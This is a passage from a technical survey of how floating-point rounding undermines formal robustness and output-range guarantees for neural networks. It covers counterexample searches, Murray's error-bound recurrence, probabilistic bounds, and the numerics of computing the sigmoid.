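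The neural-network figures also need care, because the test cases were designed to lie at the edge of a proof, as the darkened images were. Jin and colleagues started from unaltered test images, unlike Jia and Rinard, but they then found a misclassified image near each one and tested whether the verifier would certify exactly that distance. The optimisation-based verifier wrongly did so for 1,531 of 9,671 images, and the rate rose to 60.76% on a network trained to have only positive weights.

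Subtracting a small safety constant from the radius does not solve the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and the size of the values. The error was in the 13th decimal place in one MNIST example, but reached about 1,000 in a linear classifier with deliberately extreme values. Computing the radius with outward-rounded intervals reduced the attack success rate on the random linear classifiers to zero under both criteria.

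Randomized smoothing has a different weakness. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input, returns the majority class, and certifies the radius

R = σ Φ^−1(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the majority's share, and Φ^−1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof relies on nearby inputs producing overlapping sets of noisy copies. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, point out that rounding can nearly eliminate the overlap. For suitable pairs of CIFAR-10 images that differ by at most 2/255 per pixel, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other is at most about 2 × 10^−7. A classifier can therefore recognise which image the noise was added to. One that they built received a certified radius of 1.26 although an input only 0.82 away got a different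 answer.

They found almost no effect on ordinary classifiers. In one comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share of images certified at a given radius never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points between the standard method and their corrected version. They also failed to reproduce the 21.11% success rate that Jin and colleagues had reported for an attack on randomized smoothing. They suggest that some of the attack's successes may have been sampling luck, because it made many attempts and accepted a bare majority of noisy votes.

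### An exact verifier and a network that rounds

To isolate the effect of rounding in the network, Murray attacked a certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof that it is sound for the real-arithmetic network. Any false guarantee must then come from the network's execution.

The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change with the input. Let m(x) be the lead of the winning class over a rival, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for this lead. Moving the input by a distance of at most ε reduces the lead by at most Lε, so the rival can't overtake if

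m(x) > Lε.

The certifier checks this for every rival. Because L has to hold for all inputs, it is usually larger than necessary for any particular input, so the certifier rejects many robust inputs. It seemed possible that this overestimate would also compensate for rounding error.

A certified answer can change at another input x′ only if the rounding errors in the leads at x and x′ together are at least as large as the sum of two quantities. The first is m(x) − Lε, the slack by which x passed the check. The second is Lε minus the amount by which the lead actually falls between x and x′.

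Murray first searched for any false guarantees on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary, and then bisected back to find a pair of inputs on opposite sides of it. In each pair, the certifier guaranteed the first input at a radius that included the second. The search stopped after 30 pairs per model in each format, and exact arithmetic confirmed every pair.

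| Format of the network | Radii of the counterexamples | Radii as multiples of u |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 | 0.8 to 18 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 | 0.7 to 34 |
| float64 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 | 0.9 to 45 |

Although the certifier is conservative, its guarantees are unsound for the floating-point network in all three formats. The radii shrink roughly in proportion to the unit roundoff, but counterexamples remain even in float64.

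The float32 radii are far too small to matter for ordinary images. Two different images with 8-bit pixels are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, which is about 2,000 times the largest float32 radius in the table. The largest float16 radii exceed this minimum distance but are still only about 1/16 of the smallest of the three models' standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10).

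A second search, closer to practical use, took every test image certified at the standard radius and looked for another 8-bit image within that radius that the float32 network classified differently. It used 200 gradient-guided steps and five restarts per image, and found no counterexample for any of the three models.

### Why cancelling biases magnify rounding

The last result depends on the rounding errors being small, and the certifier never checks that they are. A change to the running example shows how they can grow. Insert a layer that adds a million to each sigmoid value, followed by a ReLU:

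h₁ = ReLU(sigmoid(2x) + 10^6), h₂ = ReLU(sigmoid(x) + 10^6), y = h₁ − h₂.

Both sums are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the two millions cancel in the subtraction. In real arithmetic, the network therefore computes the same function as before, and y ≤ 0.16 still holds.

In float32, however, the numbers just above a million are 1/16 apart. At x = 0.875, the first sum is 1,000,000.8520 and rounds to 1,000,000.875. The second is 1,000,000.7058 and rounds to 1,000,000.6875. Their difference is 0.1875, so the property fails. E4M3 gives the same output because its numbers between 1/2 and 1 are also 1/16 apart. The property fails at every float32 input between 0.85 and 0.93.

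Each rounding error is tiny relative to a million, and well within the usual bound u. Subtracting the million is exact, but it leaves the errors, which are large relative to the remaining 0.15. Without the extra layer, the sigmoid values would round to multiples of 2^−24 instead of 2^−4, so the added constant makes the rounding about a million times coarser.

Murray applied the same idea to the three trained networks, adding a large bias to every neuron in the last hidden layer and a compensating bias to the output layer. The output layer then sums very large values, and its rounding errors grow with them. The deviation increased by about six orders of magnitude. The Lipschitz constants depend only on the weights, so they did not change at all, and the certifier issued almost the same guarantees as before. The second search, which had found nothing on the original models, now succeeded on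 all three:

| Dataset | Standard radius | Added bias | Certified test images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10^6 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 × 10^6 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 × 10^6 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum counts, since the search can miss counterexamples. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal the change, because the MNIST model's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two models lost less than two percentage points.

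### Negligible or decisive?

These results may mean that rounding is negligible for ordinary float32 models. The search on certified test images found nothing at the standard radii, and the successful attacks on ordinary networks all used cases at the limit of what could be proved. Voráček and Hein had predicted this for networks with small Lipschitz constants, arguing that each layer adds an error of around 10^−8 and later layers barely magnify it.

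The biased models show where this argument can fail. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a layer magnifies an existing error, but not the size of the values in the layer, and new rounding errors grow with those values. The prediction was right for the trained models because their intermediate values were moderate.

On the other reading, rounding is decisive, because a real-arithmetic verifier can't distinguish the trained models from the biased ones. It analyses almost the same function in both cases and reaches almost the same verdict. The guarantee therefore doesn't show whether the rounding is harmless, which has to be established separately.

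For a float32 network from a trusted source, with moderate intermediate values and a comfortable margin, a false guarantee at an ordinary radius looks unlikely. The direct evidence is an incomplete search on three fairly small models, which supports an engineering judgement but is not a proof. If the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier, a real-arithmetic guarantee should not be trusted until there is a bound on the deviation. The same caution makes sense for narrower formats even without an attacker, because their rounding errors are thousands of times larger and none of these experiments repeated the test-image search below float32.

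Murray's own certifier subtracts such a bound from the lead before deciding. It rejected every false guarantee found in these searches, but it certified nothing on the biased models at the standard radii.

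## Bounding the rounding error from layer to layer

The bound that Murray's certifier subtracts comes from applying classical error analysis layer by layer. It does not depend on which way each operation rounds, so the same bound can hold for every input in a region.

### One operation

Let ∘ stand for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. As long as the result does not overflow, the program computes

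fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ h,

where h is half the smallest positive subnormal. The term δ is the relative rounding error, and η covers results that round to a subnormal, for which the relative limit u fails. Additions and subtractions don't need η, because the format can represent any subnormal sum exactly.

In float32, h is 2^−150, which is negligible. In E4M3 it is 2^−10, or about 0.001, which matters if the weights or activations are small. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) cites an analysis by Mary and Mikaitis of formats with such a narrow range. In these formats, rounding, underflow and overflow all limit accuracy, but suitable scaling keeps the underflow errors below the rounding errors.

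Some systems replace subnormals with zero. For these, h becomes the smallest normal number (2^−126 in float32), additions also need an η, and a subnormal input counts as an initial error. Murray shows that a guarantee computed with these larger constants holds whether or not a system replaces subnormals with zero, and is only very slightly weaker in float32.

### A dot product, in any order

A neuron's weighted sum is a dot product, w₁z₁ + … + w_n z_n. Take n = 3, add from left to right, and leave out η for the moment. The program rounds three products and two sums, so it computes

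[(w₁z₁(1 + δ₁) + w₂z₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₃) + w₃z₃(1 + δ₄)](1 + δ₅).

Multiplying this out gives every product its own string of factors:

w₁z₁(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₃)(1 + δ₅) + w₂z₂(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)(1 + δ₅) + w₃z₃(1 + δ₄)(1 + δ₅).

Each product has one factor from its own multiplication and one from every addition it passes through. With n terms there are n − 1 additions, so no product has more than n factors. Each factor lies between 1 − u and 1 + u, so a string of them differs from 1 by at most

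γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1.

The error of the whole dot product is therefore limited by

|fl(w·z) − w·z| ≤ γ_n (|w₁z₁| + … + |w_n z_n|),

plus (1 + γ_n)nh for the subnormal terms.

Nothing in this argument depends on adding from left to right. Any order is a binary tree with n − 1 additions, and a term can't pass through more additions than the tree contains. A different order changes which factors a term collects, but not the maximum number. A fused multiply-add only removes a factor. (Murray's machine-checked proof covers the left-to-right order. For other orders it relies on this textbook argument.)

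A bound that covers every order of summation is looser than one for a balanced tree, where each of 784 terms passes through at most 10 additions. With a balanced tree, the exponent would be 11 instead of 784, which in float16 lowers the factor from 0.47 to 0.005. An engineer who can guarantee such an order may use the smaller factor.

The table gives γ_n for n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and n = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, assuming the program rounds every product and running total to the format.

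| Format | n·u, n = 784 | γ_n, n = 784 | n·u, n = 3,072 | γ_n, n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 8.7 × 10^−14 | 8.7 × 10^−14 | 3.4 × 10^−13 | 3.4 × 10^−13 |
| float32 | 4.7 × 10^−5 | 4.7 × 10^−5 | 1.8 × 10^−4 | 1.8 × 10^−4 |
| float16 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| bfloat16 | 3.1 | 20 | 12 | 160,000 |

γ_n is almost equal to n·u while n·u is small, then grows exponentially. Once γ_n exceeds 1, the bound permits an error larger than the sum of the absolute products, so it can't determine the sign of the result. This makes the bound useless for bfloat16 at both lengths and for float16 at length 3,072.

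Many texts use the slightly larger constant nu/(1 − nu), which is meaningless once nu reaches 1. Murray's exact form still holds there but is no longer useful, so the certifier rejects models with a layer where nu ≥ 1.

### From one layer to the next

Consider a neuron with a single weight w. It should receive z, but it receives z + d because earlier layers have already rounded. The program computes w(z + d)(1 + θ), where |θ| ≤ γ. Subtracting the correct value, wz, leaves

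wd(1 + θ) + θwz.

The part with d is the inherited error, scaled by the weight. The other part is the error made in this layer, which is proportional to wz and appears even if d is zero.

For a whole layer, Murray measures the deviation by the length of the vector of individual deviations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector, replaces |w|. The rounding terms use the norm of |W|, which is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value, because two products can cancel even when their rounding errors don't. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, ‖W‖ is about 1.41 but ‖|W|‖ is 2.

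Let D_ℓ be an upper limit on the deviation after layer ℓ, and r_ℓ an upper limit on the length of the real-arithmetic vector there. For a ReLU network, Murray's recurrence is

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ, with

- α_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ + γ_{n+1} ‖|W_ℓ|‖
- β_ℓ = γ_{n+1} ‖|W_ℓ|‖ r_{ℓ−1} + u‖b_ℓ‖ + a very small term for subnormals

The index is n + 1 because adding the bias is one more rounded addition. The recurrence starts from D_0 = 0, since the program receives its input exactly. If the region contains all inputs within ε of x, then r_0 is the length of x plus ε, and each later r_ℓ is ‖W_ℓ‖ r_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖. After three layers,

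D_3 = α_3 α_2 β_1 + α_3 β_2 + β_3,

so every later layer can magnify an error from the first.

As an invented example, suppose a ReLU network has three layers of 784 neurons and no biases, with ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖|W|‖ = 10 in every layer, and its inputs have length at most 10. The vectors after the three layers have lengths of at most 20, 40 and 80. In float32, α is about 2.0005, and the deviation bounds are 0.0047, 0.019 and 0.056. In float16, α rises to 6.7, and the bounds are 47, 405 and about 2,900, the last of which is 36 times the output's maximum length. The unit roundoff is 8,192 times as large in float16 as in float32, but the final bound is more than 50,000 times as large, because the larger roundoff increases α as well as β.

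Because worst-case errors compound like this, Yao and colleagues apply a worst-case bound only to a single operation, rather than carrying bounds through a deep network. Their system compares two runs of a model and narrows any disagreement down to that operation.

The term β also covers the biased networks on which the real-arithmetic certifier failed, because it includes both u‖b‖ and the length of the values. In the version of the running example that adds a million to each sigmoid value, the float32 error of each addition can be as large as u × 10^6, or about 0.06. The output layer subtracts one sum from the other, so the bound on the deviation is about 0.12. That is more than 11 times the margin of 0.0103, so a verifier that uses the bound would not certify the property.

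### Ruling out overflow

The error model fails if any operation overflows, because no small δ describes the difference between a finite number and infinity. A verifier must therefore rule out overflow for every input in the region before using the bound.

It isn't enough to check that the final sums fit. In E4M3, whose largest number is 448, adding 256 + 256 − 256 from left to right overflows at the first step, although the result would fit. Murray's check uses the sum of the absolute products, which limits every partial sum in every order. If S is the largest such sum for any neuron in the layer, the condition is

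S(1 + γ_n) + the largest |bias| + a very small term < the largest finite number.

S is at most the length of the longest row of W times the length of the vector that the program feeds into the layer. Rounding may have made this vector longer than the real-arithmetic one, so the bound on its length is r_{ℓ−1} + D_{ℓ−1}. But D_{ℓ−1} is valid only if the earlier layers didn't overflow. The verifier therefore has to alternate between the two calculations, checking layer 1 for overflow, computing D_1, using D_1 to check layer 2, and so on. The argument isn't circular, because D_0 is zero and needs no check.

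### From a margin to a guarantee over a region

For an output-range property, if a verifier has proved that the real-arithmetic output is at most c − D throughout the region, and the deviation is at most D there, then the program's output is at most c there.

Robustness takes one more step, because Murray's certifier starts from a floating-point output. As before, m(x) is the winning class's lead over a rival in real arithmetic, and L is a Lipschitz constant for it. Let m̂(x) be the lead in the program's output. Let E_x limit the difference between m and m̂ at x, and let E_ball limit it at every input within ε of x. For any such input x′:

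- m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_x, by the rounding bound at x
- m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε, by the Lipschitz constant
- m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball, by the rounding bound at x′

Putting these together gives Murray's Theorem 6.2. If

m̂(x) − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0

for every rival, and no layer can overflow, then the program gives the same answer at every representable input within ε of x. Suppose the lead is 2.0 and Lε is 1.5. The two rounding terms may then add up to anything below 0.5.

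Both terms come from the recurrence, plus a final step for the difference between two output scores. The program rounds the two scores separately, so the bound has to allow for their errors adding up.

The argument uses real arithmetic as an intermediate step because a Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network does not apply to the floating-point program. Rounding can change the program's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In the running example, the real-arithmetic slope never exceeds 0.25, but between x = 0.9375 and x = 1 the E4M3 output falls from 0.1875 to 0.125, a change as large as the change in x.

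The rounding terms grow with the length of the whole input, while Lε depends only on the perturbation, so rounding matters most when the input is large and the perturbation is small. On Murray's CIFAR-10 model, the rounding terms were on average slightly larger than Lε, but on a handwriting model with the same hidden layers they were only 8% of Lε.

### Tightening the bound with a float64 run

The recurrence assumes the worst at every layer, so D usually far exceeds the deviation that actually occurs. Murray tightens it by running the same weights in float64 before deployment. At a given input x, the deviation of the float32 network is at most

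the measured distance between the float32 and float64 values + the deviation bound for float64.

In the invented network, the float64 bound after three layers is about 10^−10. If the two runs differ by 0.00001, the deviation bound at x drops from 0.056 to just over 0.00001. The float64 run has to use the same weights, which is possible because float64 can represent every float32 number exactly.

This reduces E_x but not E_ball, since nobody can run the network on every input within ε of x. For E_ball, Murray uses the float64 run to replace the limits r_ℓ, which are also based on the worst case at every layer. The new limit is the length measured at x, plus the most that changing the input by ε can add, plus the float64 error. If the measured length after two layers of the invented network is 6 and ε is 0.3, the new limit is 6 + 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 7.2 instead of 40, and β_3 shrinks in the same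 proportion. The overflow checks still use the original limits.

The proof remains valid because the measurements describe only x. Worst-case bounds still cover the other inputs in the region, regardless of the order in which the deployed program adds terms.

### Adding low-precision products in float32

Hardware for matrix multiplication often keeps its running totals in a wider format than its inputs. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the large matrix products in 16-bit inference usually take 16-bit inputs and accumulate in 32 bits. The program then rounds the result to 16 bits before the next product.

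Accumulating in float32 removes most of the error. The product of two float16 significands has at most 22 bits and fits into float32's 24, so the multiplications are exact. The additions round with float32's much smaller u, and only the final conversion rounds to float16. For 784 terms, the factor falls from 0.47 to about 0.0005. It also hardly depends on the number of terms any more, since the float32 bound for the additions does not reach the error of one float16 rounding until 8,192 terms.

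Murray leaves this case to future work, but the same derivation goes through with two different values of u. For the invented network, whose output has length at most 80, it gives these bounds on the deviation after three layers:

| Format of stored values | Every operation in that format | Sums in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| float16 | 2,900 | 0.17 |
| bfloat16 | 9 × 10^7 | 1.0 |
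| E4M3 | overflow check fails | 16 |

In the narrow formats, nearly all of the remaining error comes from storing the values between layers. The 4-bit format E2M1 is an extreme case, with only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and a u of 1/4. Shi (2026) explains in *Beyond atol and rtol* that the 4-bit formats in current use also give each block of 16 or 32 values a shared scale factor. The same calculation for E2M1 gives a bound of 76, almost the full length of the output, even without counting small values that round to zero, so a worst-case guarantee for FP4 inference would need very large margins.

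The label "float32 accumulation" also needs checking. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the FP8 units in NVIDIA's Hopper and Ada GPUs accumulate with only about 13 fractional bits. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Hopper's FP8 accumulation has a precision between half and single, and one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, has at least single precision. The documentation gives no figure for the B200 and B300. If 13 bits correspond roughly to u = 2^−13, γ_n for 784 terms is about 0.1, which is larger than the error from storing the result in E4M3. These units also truncate instead of rounding to nearest. Murray's bound covers other rounding directions if 2u replaces u, but it does not cover the way the hardware aligns the products before adding them.

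Float32 sums of FP8 products can be exact, but only if all the products share a scale. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) achieves this for fewer than 2^16 terms. A product of two 4-bit significands has 8 bits, which leaves 16 of float32's 24 significand bits for the sum to grow. Unscaled E4M3 products range from 2^−18 to about 200,000, which is too wide for 24 bits.

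These figures exclude the error from converting trained weights to a narrower format, because the recurrence compares the program with a real-arithmetic network that has the same stored weights. If the proof is about the original weights, the conversion adds a separate error. Šíma and Vidnerová analyse this error in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*.

### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

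*A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2018) models the errors as independent random variables with mean zero instead of assuming the worst case. The errors then partly cancel, so their total grows with √n instead of n. Roughly, λ√n·u replaces the worst-case γ_n, where a larger λ makes the bound looser but less likely to fail.

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, extended this to whole networks. Their bound fails with a probability of at most 2e^(−λ²/2) times the number of weights. One of their test networks has 897,000 weights, so λ = 6 keeps the failure probability below 3%. For its first layer, with n = 784, that choice gives:

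| Format | Worst-case factor | Probabilistic factor, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 4.7 × 10^−5 | 1.0 × 10^−5 |
| float16 | 0.47 | 0.086 |
| bfloat16 | 20 | nearly 1 |

The improvement is about fivefold in float32 and float16, but not enough to make bfloat16 sums usable. The paper's plots show a much larger improvement because they use λ = 1, where the formula gives a failure probability above 1. The theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, so the curves only indicate the typical size of the error. If the weights and inputs are random with mean zero, the factor no longer depends on n and is roughly 2.5u, plus a term for the activation function. This version came closest to the errors measured in float32 networks trained on Fashion MNIST.

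In ordinary arithmetic, however, rounding is deterministic, so a program makes the same errors every time it runs on the same input. Shi points out that the probability is therefore a property of the model, not a frequency over repeated runs, and that the model fails on structured data such as arrays of identical values. For example, starting from 16 in E4M3 and adding 1 a hundred times gives 16, because each sum rounds back to 16. The errors all have the same sign, so the total error grows in proportion to n rather than √n.

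The model works well on ordinary data. Shi's tool uses it to calculate an acceptable range for each output of a GPU kernel. On 13 operators in bfloat16, float16 and float32, the tool raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one of the GPUs, it also caught 116 of 124 deliberately introduced bugs. These results are good evidence for using such bounds in testing. But a proof over a region must also cover inputs whose rounding errors reinforce one another, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

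Stochastic rounding deliberately rounds up or down at random, with the nearer neighbour more likely. *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* (Connolly, Higham and Mary) proves that each error then has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, which is enough for the √n bound to hold. Even so, the usual form of the bound grows exponentially once n·u is large. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), which studies a small GPT-2 language model, also uses a bound based on the variance of the error, which depends on n·u² and stays small for larger n. With either bound, the probability applies to one run on one input, so it doesn't show that a single run of the program would be right on every input in the region.

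### Forward and backward error

Murray's recurrence is a forward analysis, which bounds the distance between the computed output and the correct one. A backward analysis instead finds a slightly different network that would produce the computed output exactly.

The E4M3 run of the running example at x = 0.875 shows the difference. The forward error is 0.0413. For the backward error, note that the two rounded sigmoid values, 0.875 and 0.6875, are the exact sigmoids of 1.946 and 0.788. The program's output is therefore exactly

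sigmoid(2.22x) − sigmoid(0.90x) at x = 0.875,

and the backward error is a change of about 11% in one weight and 10% in the other.

Beuzeville and colleagues prove that the computed output of any feed-forward network is the exact output of a network with slightly changed weights. In each layer, the relative change is at most γ_n, with a larger index to allow for rounding inside the activation function. This bound depends mainly on the layer sizes, so it is useful for comparing architectures. To first order, the forward error is bounded by the product of this bound and the network's condition number, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small relative changes. In their experiments, a convolutional network had about a tenth of the backward error of a fully connected one but a similar forward error, so its condition number was about ten times as large.

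El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, give a forward analysis that treats each neuron separately and uses relative errors. Their recurrence resembles Murray's, but a condition number replaces the matrix norm. For a dot product, this number is

κ = (|w₁z₁| + … + |w_n z_n|) / |w₁z₁ + … + w_n z_n|,

which is large when the terms nearly cancel. In the running example at x = 0.875, the final subtraction has κ = (0.8520 + 0.7058) / 0.1462 ≈ 10.7. The sigmoid values have relative errors of up to 2.7%, so the output can be off by up to 28.8%. The actual error was 28.3%.

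They use κ to decide where to use higher precision. Their algorithm computes each layer in FP8, estimates a condition number for every neuron, including the effect of its activation function, and recomputes only the sensitive neurons in FP16. On simulated ReLU networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, it matched the accuracy of full FP16 while recomputing at most a quarter of the sums. Most of the other sums were negative, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero whatever their exact value. With the tanh activation, the savings were smaller and the accuracy stayed below that of FP16. The algorithm uses rough estimates of κ, so it improves accuracy but does not guarantee it.

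The backward and forward analyses each describe one execution at one input and assume that it doesn't overflow. The changed weights in the backward analysis and the condition numbers in the forward one generally change from one input to the next. Shi's tool also checks one output at a time. A robustness or output-range proof must cover a whole region of inputs and include overflow checks, and of the analyses described here, only Murray's does both.

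### What the bound requires of the running example

Murray's theorem doesn't apply directly to a sigmoid network. It requires an activation function that maps 0 to 0 and that the program computes without rounding, and the sigmoid meets neither condition. But the recurrence can still show how accurately the program has to compute the sigmoid.

Multiplying x by 2 or 1 is exact, so there is no deviation before the sigmoids. Let e be the largest error in either computed sigmoid value. The subtraction can add the two errors together, and it makes a relative error of at most u itself, so

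deviation ≤ 2e + u(|y| + 2e).

The property y ≤ 0.16 still holds if this bound is no more than the margin of 0.0103. Since |y| is at most 0.1497, e can be as large as 0.0051 in float32 and 0.0048 in bfloat16. In E4M3, the limit is only 0.0004, because the general model allows for a subtraction error nearly as large as the margin. The subtraction at x = 0.875 was exact, but the sigmoid errors there were 0.0230 and 0.0183, several times too large even without that allowance.

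## The sigmoid as computed in floating point

Murray's theory doesn't cover the sigmoid, because the sigmoid returns 1/2 at 0 and a program computes it with an exponential, an addition and a division, each of which can round. Murray expects rounding in the activation to add one term to a bound already proved, but doesn't derive that term. The term depends on e, the largest error in any computed sigmoid value.

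### Three roundings in one sigmoid

Let s be the exact value of sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)). The program negates a, which is exact, and then rounds up to three times:

- The library's exponential returns exp(−a)(1 + δ₁), where |δ₁| is at most some v.
- The addition multiplies the sum by 1 + δ₂, with |δ₂| ≤ u.
- The division multiplies the quotient by 1 + δ₃, with |δ₃| ≤ u.

The exponential makes up only a fraction 1 − s of the sum, so its error shrinks by that factor. The program returns

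s(1 + δ₃) / [(1 + δ₂)(1 + (1 − s)δ₁)],

which to first order differs from s by at most s(2u + (1 − s)v).

If the exponential is correctly rounded, v equals u and the error stays below about 2u, with the worst case near s = 1. A sigmoid that rounds only once, at the end, is off by at most u/2, because floating-point numbers between 1/2 and 1 are u apart. The worst-case bound for the three-step version is therefore about four times as large.

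In the running example, where a = 0.875 in E4M3, rounding after each operation gives a different result from rounding the exact sigmoid once. exp(−0.875) is 0.4169, which rounds to 0.40625. Adding 1 gives 1.40625, which rounds to 1.375, and 1/1.375 is 0.7273, which rounds to 0.75. The exact sigmoid is 0.7058, which rounds to 0.6875.

### Equivalent formulas, different verdicts

Manino and colleagues list a second formula for the same function, ½(1 + tanh(a/2)). Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the first by exp(a) gives a third, exp(a) / (1 + exp(a)). All three agree in real arithmetic. The table shows the example computed with each formula in E4M3, assuming that every operation, including exp and tanh, rounds its exact result once.

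| How the program computes the sigmoid | sigmoid(1.75) | sigmoid(0.875) | y at x = 0.875 | y at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value, rounded once | 0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| ½(1 + tanh(a/2)) | 0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| exp(a) / (1 + exp(a)) | 0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

With the formula in the second row, the property y ≤ 0.16 holds at all 113 E4M3 inputs in [−1, 1], and the largest output is 0.125. The property fails with the other three. The second-row formula is less accurate at 0.875 than rounding once, but it makes both sigmoid values too large, so the errors partly cancel in the subtraction. Nobody should rely on this kind of luck, but it shows that a floating-point proof needs to specify how the network computes the sigmoid.

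The formulas also differ far from zero. For a below about −18, tanh(a/2) rounds to −1 in float32, so the tanh formula returns exactly 0. Near a = −18, the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) still returns about 1.5 × 10^−8, which is correct to nearly full precision.

### Overflow and saturation

When a is very negative, exp(−a) overflows to infinity. This is harmless in IEEE arithmetic, because 1 + exp(−a) is then also infinite and 1 divided by infinity is 0. The exact sigmoid at float16's overflow point is only 1.5 × 10^−5, so returning 0 gives an error well inside the bound of 2u ≈ 0.001. But the error model behind that bound assumes no overflow, so a verifier has to treat this case separately.

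E4M3 has no infinities, so an overflow returns either the largest number, 448, or NaN, depending on the system. At a = −6.5, exp(−a) is about 665 and overflows. If the system returns 448, the computed sigmoid is about 0.002, which is fine. If it returns NaN, the NaN spreads to every later layer. A program can avoid the overflow by using exp(a) / (1 + exp(a)) for negative a and the usual formula otherwise, so that the exponential never exceeds 1.

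At the other end the sigmoid reaches exactly 1, which it never does over the reals. The next number above 1 is 1 + 2u, so the sum 1 + exp(−a) rounds to 1 as soon as exp(−a) is at most u. Solving for a gives

a ≥ p ln 2,

where p is the precision. A sigmoid rounded only once holds out a little longer, until 1 − s is at most u/2, which happens at about (p + 1) ln 2. The table gives the first representable inputs, rounded for float32.

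| Format | exp(−a) overflows at and below | 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) equals 1 from | Sigmoid rounded once equals 1 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | −88.72 | 16.64 | 17.33 |
| float16 | −11.09 | 7.625 | 8.32 |
| E4M3 | −6.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |

(In E4M3, p ln 2 is 2.77, but the rounding of the exponential itself lets 2.75 through.)

Saturation makes some properties of the real sigmoid false in floating point. The real sigmoid is always below 1, but in float32 the computed value at a = 17 is exactly 1. The symmetry sigmoid(−a) = 1 − sigmoid(a) also fails. In float32, sigmoid(−20) is about 2 × 10^−9 while 1 − sigmoid(20) is 0, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

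Manino and colleagues checked many such textbook properties by running every float32 input. They tested 57 properties of common activation functions, including monotonicity, symmetry and bounds on the slope, and found that 44 hold. Of 58 properties of the underlying mathematical functions, 42 hold.

### What a mathematical library guarantees

Those verdicts depend on the assumption that the library rounds every function correctly, and Manino and colleagues warn that some may be wrong if it doesn't. Neither IEEE 754 nor the C standard guarantees correct rounding for every function. C99 leaves even the accuracy of addition and division to the implementation, although C23 is intended to make C's mathematical functions comply with IEEE 754.

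The comparison covers two libraries, CORE-MATH and MUSL. CORE-MATH returns correctly rounded results, using algorithms with formal correctness proofs, so v = u. MUSL guarantees correct rounding only for the square root. Its documentation states that other functions "should have small ulp error", where an ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at a given value. This describes an aim but doesn't give the numerical error bound that a proof needs.

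The sigmoid is not very sensitive to error in the exponential. If the exponential is off by up to one ulp, then v = 2u and the first-order bound on the sigmoid's error is still 2u. If it is off by up to four ulps, then v = 8u and the bound rises to only about 3.1u, because the exponential's error has little effect when s is close to 1 and is scaled down by s when s is small.

For float32, an engineer can also measure the exponential's error instead of relying on the documentation. The function takes one argument and float32 has about 4.3 billion bit patterns, so a program can compare the result for every input with a rigorous high-precision value. Unlike most measurements in this field, this exhaustive test proves a bound on the error, at least for that build of the library on that hardware. Testing the whole sigmoid in the same way gives e directly.

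### When larger inputs give smaller outputs

Interval verifiers usually evaluate a sigmoid only at the two ends of the input interval, which is valid for the real sigmoid because it is increasing. If the floating-point sigmoid ever decreases, an input between the ends can produce an output outside the range between the two computed endpoint outputs.

The earlier SoftSign example from Manino and colleagues, x / (|x| + 1), shows how that happens. As x increases from 15 to 15.00000286, the float32 result drops from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. At the second input, the exact denominator is 16.00000286, which lies midway between two float32 numbers and rounds up to 16.00000381, so the denominator grows by more than the numerator.

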